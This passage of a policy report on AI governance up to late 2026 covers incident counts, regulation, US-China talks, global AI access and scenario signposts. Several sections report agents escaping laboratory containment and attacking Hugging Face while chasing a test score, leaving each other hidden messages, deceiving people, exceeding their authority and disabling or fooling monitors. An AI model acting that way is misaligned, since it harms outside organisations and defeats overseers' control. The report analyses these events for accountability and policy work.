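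In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and says it has published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided who is right. OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but if every laboratory has the problem, that is a reason to investigate the others as well.

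The European Union has moved more slowly. In October its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson for the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

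A formal investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as failures to assess risk. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the act covers them. If it does not, the EU has a strong enforcement power that does not apply to the clearest recent failure of prevention.

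### What incident counts can show

Judging whether AI is causing more harm overall requires data on many cases, such as those in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, nearly twenty times as many.

The monitor's software finds incidents in news reports, so the count depends on journalism as well as on harm. In 2019 a reporter might have described a fraudulent phone call without asking whether AI had produced the voice. Since chatbots became popular, a story involving AI has been more newsworthy, and more editors have assigned reporters to cover AI. If the number of harmful events doubled between 2019 and 2024 while the share reported as AI stories rose tenfold, the count would rise twentyfold. Other combinations would produce the same increase, so readers cannot tell from the count alone which one occurred.

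Wider use also raises the number of incidents. If twenty times as many people use a product that is as dangerous as before, roughly twenty times as many will have accidents. Society suffers more harm, but the product has not become less safe. Aviation authorities therefore measure accidents per flight. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI, such as serious incidents per million hours of work by agents.

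The count can also miss harm. Most of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges never became news stories. Local harm in countries with few reporters, or in languages the software handles badly, is likely to go unrecorded. And in a total, an embarrassing chatbot reply counts as much as a break-in by 700 agents. The figures are good evidence that AI incidents have become a regular part of public life, but they don't reliably show how fast the danger is growing.

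### Rules that bind developers

The EU has the most extensive binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements on transparency and risk reduction against the developers of general-purpose models. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to political pressure. That same summer, the EU postponed by 16 months the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

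The US federal government relies on AI developers to cooperate. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention testing. A federal centre for AI standards does test models before release, under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Brookings finds it unclear whether the new scheme will be linked to that testing.

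California, Illinois and New York require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

The July break-in reveals a weakness that these rules share to different degrees.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover internal tests like those of July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | Disputed, because the act exempts research |
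| State laws in California, Illinois and New York | Yes | In part, since developers must disclose how they test for catastrophic risks |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No, since access begins shortly before release |
| California's consumer and nuisance law | Yes | Undecided, pending the lawsuit against OpenAI |

Most of the attention goes to the public release of a model. Product regulation usually works this way because most products are harmless until they are sold, but an AI agent that can reach the internet from a laboratory can do harm before release. The main model in the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a government with 30 days of access before each release would not have seen it.

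Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which may change American law. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer, describes strong legislation as much more likely than before, but Trump could veto it, and an override takes two thirds of each house. Congress can investigate without his agreement, so greater scrutiny of AI companies is more likely in 2027 than a binding federal law.

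Regulators also need people and equipment to use their powers. Chatham House puts the money set aside for enforcing and implementing the AI Act at €1 billion, while the largest cloud companies expected to invest $527 billion in 2026 alone. Regulators do not have to match that spending, but they need enough computing power and expertise to check developers' claims. Chatham House finds that most agencies still depend on developers' own reports or voluntary access.

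### Summits and the US-China talks

Governments held several AI summits in the summer of 2026, and the resulting texts mostly concern trade and cooperation. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington in favour of AI-led growth. The statement came out of a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither the statement nor Pax Silica's founding declaration is binding. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. As Brookings describes them, neither the June statement nor the Shanghai agreement commits a government to limit what its developers do.

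Safety was more prominent at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where delegates could draw on a first report from the UN's scientific panel. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The dialogue's current mandate allows only one more meeting.

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than their summits suggest. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits Trump's visit to China in May with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda before they met again in September. After that meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue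 on AI and an emergency channel for communicating about incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes both as formal arrangements that the two countries were taking forward in November.

Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese account of the meeting called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

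The two countries have therefore created a place to talk and a way to send a warning. The promise about military decisions, which would matter most in a scenario such as Hot War, rests on one official's spoken account. An unwritten promise has some value, since a leader who breaks it may lose trust. But each side can remember it differently, and officials who were not in the room have no written text to follow.

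The incident channel could help in a crisis if someone recognises the incident in time. OpenAI did not connect the activity on its own network with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so the US government could not have warned Beijing before then. The channel also does not address verification. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its own industry through an international agreement.

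The break-in and the other incidents of the summer were a small test of Chatham House's view that serious international governance will have to wait for a crisis. The dialogue, the lawsuit and the European requests for information followed, but no binding international rule did, perhaps because the shock was too small. Concern about catastrophic risks was also rising for other reasons, so the timing alone does not prove that the break-in caused any of these steps.

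### Developers who ask for a slower pace

Some of the strongest calls for new limits have come from the AI industry. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

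In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The evaluators look like the most useful part of the plan for preventing another attack like the one in July. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after that attack, but an outsider with access in May might have asked why agents were leaving one another messages. The waiting period addresses a different danger, that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can check the results. A wait that bound only American companies could use up much of their three-month lead over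 Chinese open-weight models. That is a reason to seek a similar commitment from China, and perhaps for Congress to hesitate until there is one.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped to its own advantage, for example by making it harder for new companies to compete (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The worry has some basis. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 10% from one earning $100 million. Large companies also have the staff to influence technical standards, and could use those standards to discredit open-weight models that undercut their prices.

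Supporters of the plan have several answers. It covers frontier laboratories, where training is already so expensive that an audit would add little to the cost, and a law could exempt smaller developers. The plan would also let the government stop the plan's own proponents from training a model, which would make little sense as a request if they only wanted to keep rivals out. The employees who signed the July letter do not set company strategy, although many may own shares. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also violate competition law, so they have a legitimate reason to ask governments for common rules.

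These answers do not rule out capture, but they show where to look for it: in who appoints the evaluators, how the law defines a frontier laboratory, and whether it treats open-weight models more harshly than their risks justify. A country still trying to build its own AI might object even to a fair law, because slowing frontier development could come with tighter limits on newcomers. The companies' motives matter less than how the rules are designed. OpenAI gave something up when it held back its largest training run after the break-in, which makes its support for pacing more credible, but it was also repairing its own failure and could resume whenever it chose.

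### What is improving, and what nobody measures

Prevention is failing in at least one important respect, because the best models can now get out of environments that leading developers built to contain them. The July break-in fits a pattern that METR (2026) reported in June, in which agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or seem to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The July agents also seem to have been trying to pass a test, which is somewhat reassuring about their aims but less so about the consequences, since pursuing a test score was enough to make them attack another company.

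Detection is the most promising part of prevention. METR found that the most advanced models still reasoned through hard tasks in ordinary language, which people and other AI systems can read, and that real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions. It also found that these systems varied in quality and that agents could disable or fool them. The gains could disappear if future models reasoned in a form nobody can read, as they do in Unstable Pause.

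Accountability has improved from a low base. Companies have disclosed serious failures, outsiders have read the transcripts, and authorities on two continents have demanded answers. Much of this was impossible a few years ago, when the AI Act was not in force and no developer had let outsiders investigate an incident of this kind. Yet the investigators depended on OpenAI's permission, and no regulator or court has so far penalized OpenAI or Anthropic for the summer's break-ins. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had only part of that access.

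Some of the most important quantities are not publicly measured. Nobody outside the companies knows how often their agents escape control or how many tests they run, so even a reliable figure of 80 incidents could describe a common failure or a very rare one. Chinese developers have published no comparable investigation, which may mean that they had fewer incidents or that they disclosed less. Nobody regularly counts how many people harmed by AI receive compensation or even an explanation. For most of the world's population, the record on accountability consists of what a few American companies chose to publish and what authorities in California and Brussels could obtain.

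## The record on access and participation up to late 2026

The record on inclusion over the past two years is mixed, like the record on safety. AI use is growing almost everywhere, but a few companies and countries still own most of what is needed to build it. Poorer countries have gained seats in new international forums, though none of these forums can impose binding rules on developers.

### Who uses AI

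Microsoft regularly estimates AI adoption, which its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot. The latest estimates cover 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026) and put worldwide adoption at 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026 (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026, in Chinese).

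The table compares the Global North (roughly, rich countries) with the Global South (roughly, developing countries). The earlier rates come from two Microsoft reports, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
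| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft calls this a widening divide, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, because adoption grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period. That is still disappointing for the South, where adoption has to grow faster than in the North to catch up. At its recent pace of about three percentage points a year, the South would need roughly four years to reach the North's present rate.

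Even so, most AI users probably live in the South. For the regional rates to average 18.8%, about a fifth of working-age people must live in the North, which would put roughly two thirds of users in the South. Faulty or dangerous AI products would therefore harm many people in countries that had little part in making them.

Adoption figures tend to overstate how much people use AI, because they count a student who asks a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works with AI agents all day. They also do not distinguish people who lack access to AI from people who don't want it.

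Poverty explains part of the gap in AI use. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in 2025, the gap widens sharply in countries where income per head is below $20,000. In some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia, fewer than 10% of people used AI. Nearly four billion people lacked basics such as electricity, an internet connection or a device. But wealth does not guarantee high adoption. The United States ranked 21st, at 33%, behind Singapore at 64.3%.

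AI adoption also varies with language. Microsoft found that it was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers serve only a small fraction of them well, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Developers have not served more than 1,000 languages that already have the data and other foundations AI needs.

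Developers can close this gap when they have a reason to. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth in adoption to models that handle Asian languages better, and adoption in Japan rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in a single quarter. But Japan is a rich market. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and the UN panel cites Tigrinya machine translations that rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

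Models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English. A Tigrinya speaker who gets online may therefore get a less useful and more dangerous product than an English speaker would. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety and inclusion can fail for the same people and for the same reason.

### Who can build it

The country with the most computing power is thus only 21st in adoption, so a country's use of AI is a poor indicator of its capacity to build it. Capacity is much more concentrated than use. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) states that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, adding the UN panel's figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

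The UN panel took those shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles public information on about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer when it started up. The paper adds up performance by the country where each system is located.

Their 90% describes where known AI supercomputers were located in early 2025. It does not show who uses them, because customers can rent many of them from abroad. It also does not separate the machines used for the leading models from the rest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

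The data also cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The known machines in the United States and China thus account for between 9% and 18% of world capacity, and the 90% assumes that the machines missing from the data have a similar distribution. Pilz and colleagues think the overall picture is broadly representative. Other measures, which count different things, also find a high concentration:

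| Share | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known AI supercomputers located in the United States and China, early 2025 |
| 86% | Microsoft | Data-centre capacity located in the United States and China |
| 71% | Epoch AI | AI compute owned by five American companies, end of 2025 |
| 88% | UN panel | Notable AI models from American and Chinese institutions, 2025 (94 of 107) |

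Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has risen since early 2024, when it was 63%. These companies also own data centres abroad, so a country can host a large data centre without controlling it, and may lose the service if its government falls out with Washington.

A few other countries have leverage. The Dutch company ASML supplies at least 80% of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC has a similar share of leading-edge chip production. But Malawi has no comparable product to withhold.

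Most countries do not need a frontier model of their own. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt affordable, task-specific AI to local languages and needs. This takes far less compute than building a frontier model, though it still requires electricity, data and skilled people. It would give these countries useful AI and some capacity, but no influence over how frontier AI develops.

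### The count of 118 countries

The most quoted figure on voice is that 118 countries have no part in global AI governance. It comes from the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, published in September 2024. The body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the UN's 193 members had joined:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
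- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the British summit (2023)
- a ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024).

Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. A country counted as having joined only if it had endorsed the text itself; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

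| UN regional group | Members | Parties to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The choice of initiatives partly determined this result. Only G7 members could sign the G7 statement, so no other country could have joined all seven. Several of the other texts came from clubs or invitation-only meetings. The count is therefore a fair measure of who took part in those groups and meetings, but it leaves out what the absent countries did elsewhere. The body excluded purely regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024.

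Later publications dropped these details. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice". In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", citing another UN agency's 2025 report. This appears to be the same count, put in the present tense and without the list of seven. By then the count was two years old, and the UN had opened two new bodies to all regions.

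### New forums

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and eight come from African countries, which had hardly any experts in the large risk survey. The panel assesses evidence but does not recommend policy, so it gives scientists from poorer countries influence over which questions get asked, but not over the rules.

Every UN member could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. If it counted as an eighth initiative, the number of countries with no seat in any of them might fall close to zero. But a seat gives little influence when a forum makes no binding decisions. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes discussions of languages, oversight and human rights, but no commitments by governments or developers. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital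 law organisation in Nairobi, pointed out that even well-meaning discussions take place disproportionately in Geneva. The second dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes China's offer of training and infrastructure to developing countries and its bid for greater influence over global governance. Members could gain capacity from this, but their influence over the organisation will depend on how it makes decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries can block spending that rich countries want, and members of the new organisation would need similar power over China.

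The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025) sets out the Chinese case for reform at length. One of its two leaders works at Cambridge and the contributors include several other foreigners, but all 14 members of the writing group work for institutions in China. The report argues that unequal development has left some countries much less able than others to take part in governance, and it recommends a system centred on the UN. It criticises export controls and presents China's new organisation as a contribution to global governance, which matches Beijing's position.

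The report's survey of existing rules is easier to check and supplements the UN count. It lists an African Union strategy, guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, an Arab strategy and declarations from Latin America. Many of the 118 countries have therefore helped to write rules, but these have little influence over the companies that build the leading models.

### What the UN panel found

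The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel describes the preliminary text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The text omits military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the panel's mandate.

The UN's press release (UN, 2026) says that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report itself finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Evidence is accumulating that some agents already do. Ten days after publication, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

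Outsiders can hardly judge the risk, though the lack of a guarantee does not mean that disaster is likely. The UN panel's complaint is as much about how the risk is measured as about the danger. The panel finds that the companies being evaluated largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

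The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late. They already have more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and rarely measure whether they work. More rules would not help much unless someone checked their effects.

The UN panel argues that access to AI alone does not bring benefits. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment. In a Turkish experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved maths practice results by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had used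 no AI.

The Turkish result is a reason not to treat adoption as a measure of success. A ministry that gave every pupil a free chatbot could raise its country's adoption rate while its pupils learned less. The ministry might not notice, because most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries.

The panel thinks poorer countries are also more exposed to harm because they depend on foreign software and have fewer resources to respond to misuse. It says, for example, that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Researchers have also estimated that people used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries. The panel considers the main economic question, who will receive the gains, unresolved. AI may narrow differences in skill between workers doing the same task while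 widening gaps between companies and between countries.

The panel's remedies include public investment in languages and computing, regional safety institutes, and coalitions of countries that pool money, data and energy. The panel also mentions a Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General has proposed. These ideas are sensible, but the panel can only describe them, and others must fund them. The five largest American cloud companies plan to spend about $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, roughly three times as much as the rest of the world combined.

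### Why access may keep widening

AI services have spread faster than electricity or the internet did. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, many for free. Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI also comes to about a billion people. Adoption rose in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026.

Open-weight models widen capacity as well as use. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one about six months. In October, Epoch AI put the overall gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

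A three-month delay hardly matters to a hospital or a school. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that users of an open-weight model can keep sensitive data in their own country, and that the model's developer cannot cut them off. Developers in the Global South have adapted such models to predict crop yields and read medical images. However, the largest models need expensive chips, so a free download alone is not enough to run them. The three-month figure also excludes the stronger models that companies have not released.

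### What could reverse it

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

The World Internet Conference's report says that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. That can be true even though Chinese companies have fallen far behind in domestic chips, because they have kept up in models. If the chip shortage eventually slows these companies down, it will also affect countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models, although Washington did not aim the controls at those countries.

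Low revenue is another weakness. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Giving models away can attract customers, but a company short of money may charge for its best ones. No law or treaty obliges any developer to keep publishing models, and much of the recent progress in access depends on a few companies continuing to find publishing worthwhile.

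Developers have also begun to withhold their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, published comparisons would leave out those models and could show the gap between open and closed models disappearing even as it grew.

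### The dispute over gatekeeping

These worries were prominent at the United Nations in September 2026. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The increase shows how far interest has spread, but a country can mention AI in a speech without having any power over how it is governed.

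Developing countries took different positions on AI governance, as shown by the statements collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Barbados wanted every state to have the opportunity to shape the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. These policies might attract investment but would weaken accountability. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

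Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the sharpest warning, in the Security Council rather than the Assembly's general debate. He took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but said pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies could use safety as a reason to control who gets the technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both supported a slower pace, addressed the same session.

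The case for some restrictions is still strong, as the Mythos preview illustrates. Within weeks, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Countries with few security experts would probably have suffered most if criminals had found those flaws first, so the delay protected Pakistan as well as the United States.

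Pakistan did not get the same protection, however. A repaired browser is safer for everyone who installs the update, but software that a Pakistani bank wrote for itself does not get the same check unless the bank can use the model too. Anthropic chose which organisations had access, so a government that wants its hospitals and power grid included has to persuade a foreign company or the government that regulates it.

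Dar's worry also applies more to permanent restrictions than to short delays. Delaying a new frontier model by a few months does little harm in a country where one person in ten uses AI, because the existing models remain available. Permanent limits on chips or open-weight models would do far more harm, since they would block the cheapest way to build capacity. Yet the UN panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models as "almost none", and finds it insufficient even for closed ones. Keeping access to open models therefore leaves a country exposed to the risk that someone will use them against it.

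Whether a restriction is gatekeeping depends largely on who can check the reason for it. Developers set their own thresholds for withholding a model, and no outside body has to verify them. A company could withhold a model because it is dangerous or because using it privately is more profitable, and foreign governments would see the same announcement in both cases. In September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, backed by 22 leaders, for independent evaluation, testing before release and common standards. These measures would answer part of Dar's objection if the evaluators included people from countries like Pakistan. Most governments, including many rich ones, still lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model.

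## Signals of drift toward the worst case

The record up to late 2026 is mixed on both safety and inclusion, so it does not show which of the OECD's four scenarios the world is heading for, though later events may. A signal is an observation that is more likely if the world is heading for one scenario than for another. A threshold is the value at which a signal counts as a warning. Choosing both in advance helps because people can easily explain away or exaggerate bad news once it has arrived.

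### From assumptions to signals

The usual method starts with a plan rather than a list of available statistics. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a version that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners list their plan's assumptions about the future and identify those whose failure would force them to change the plan. For each of these that could fail within the planning period, they choose a "signpost", an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure. They then decide on shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

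Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, applies the steps to a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. The weather forecast is a signpost, phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumptions are the unstated ones, such as that the guest likes seafood.

A health ministry could use the same method when planning a medical advice service that runs on an American company's model. Such a plan assumes that the company will keep selling in the country and that a foreign safety institute will keep testing the model. If both assumptions fail, the country faces a small version of the worst case. The signposts might be the company's departure from a similar country and the end of the institute's testing agreement. The ministry could insist on a long notice period in its contract (a shaping action) and keep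 an open-weight model ready on local servers (a hedging action).

A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could see the failure coming, and how long the response would take. If the ministry needs nine months to test a replacement and its contract gives three months' notice, the notice arrives six months too late. An earlier signpost, such as the company's departure from a neighbouring country, might give the ministry enough time.

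*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) makes lead time central to the choice of signals. It studies the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term plan against floods and drought. The programme's planners estimate when current measures will stop being good enough, then subtract the lead time they need to prepare the next ones. This gives the last safe moment for a decision, and a signal is useful if it comes before then.

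Haasnoot and colleagues describe five steps for choosing warning signals. Planners identify the plan's main decisions and assumptions, the developments that could upset them, and the indicators that would reveal those developments. They then check whether each indicator gives timely and reliable warnings, and whether those warnings will convince the people who have to act. A good signal is also measurable and linked to an institution that can respond.

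Signals that appear early are often less convincing than those that appear late. Global average sea level shows a rising trend earlier than measurements along the Dutch coast, which are noisier, but flood damage is more likely to persuade a minister. Similarly, the ownership of compute may shift years before anyone loses access to a service, but that shift is weak evidence of harm. A serious accident is more convincing, but it provides evidence only after the harm has happened.

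Even a good signpost can be ambiguous. Dewar and colleagues asked what would show that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's main peacekeeper, and concluded that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would not be clear proof. Similarly, a government that leaves one AI forum may be giving up on cooperation, or may simply prefer another forum. Dewar and colleagues proposed collecting observations for and against and judging them together.

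Dewar and colleagues' best success story comes from the oil company Shell. In the 1980s, Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners asked what would have to happen before the Soviet Union opened up to the West, and looked for people who might lead such a change. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as an adviser in 1985. This example shows how specific a signpost can be, but such accounts rarely include the signposts that proved useless.

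Any fixed list also leaves out failures that nobody thought of. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) warns of "designed blindness", in which officials watch only the effects they specified at the start. The OECD's 2025 work on anticipatory governance therefore describes two kinds of monitoring. Sentinel monitoring scans news, social media and research for weak signs of change, while real-time monitoring tracks events as they happen. The OECD presents its AI Incidents Monitor as an example of both. It recommends adding foresight because neither kind shows where a weak sign might lead.

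### How much an observation should change a forecast

A signal's value depends on how much more likely it is in one scenario than in the others. Suppose that an analyst starts with a 25% probability for each of the four scenarios. The analyst then observes something that has a probability of 0.6 in the worst case, 0.3 in each mixed case and 0.1 in the best case. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observation in that scenario, then divides by the total:

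(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.325 = 46%.

The probability of the worst case has risen from 25% to 46%. A second observation of the same strength would raise it to 65%, if the two observations are independent within each scenario.

Many real signals concern only safety or only inclusion. Suppose a safety warning has a probability of 0.6 when safety fails and 0.2 when it holds. Such a warning leaves the worst case and the "inclusion only" case tied at 37.5%, because safety fails in both. More safety warnings cannot break the tie, but a warning about inclusion can. The table assumes the same probabilities for an inclusion warning when inclusion fails or holds. It also assumes a good sign has a probability of 0.1 in the worst case, 0.3 in each mixed case and 0.6 in the best case.

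| Observations | Worst case | Inclusion only | Safety only | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One general warning | 46% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| Two general warnings | 65% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| One safety warning | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Two safety warnings | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| One safety and one inclusion warning | 56% | 19% | 19% | 6% |
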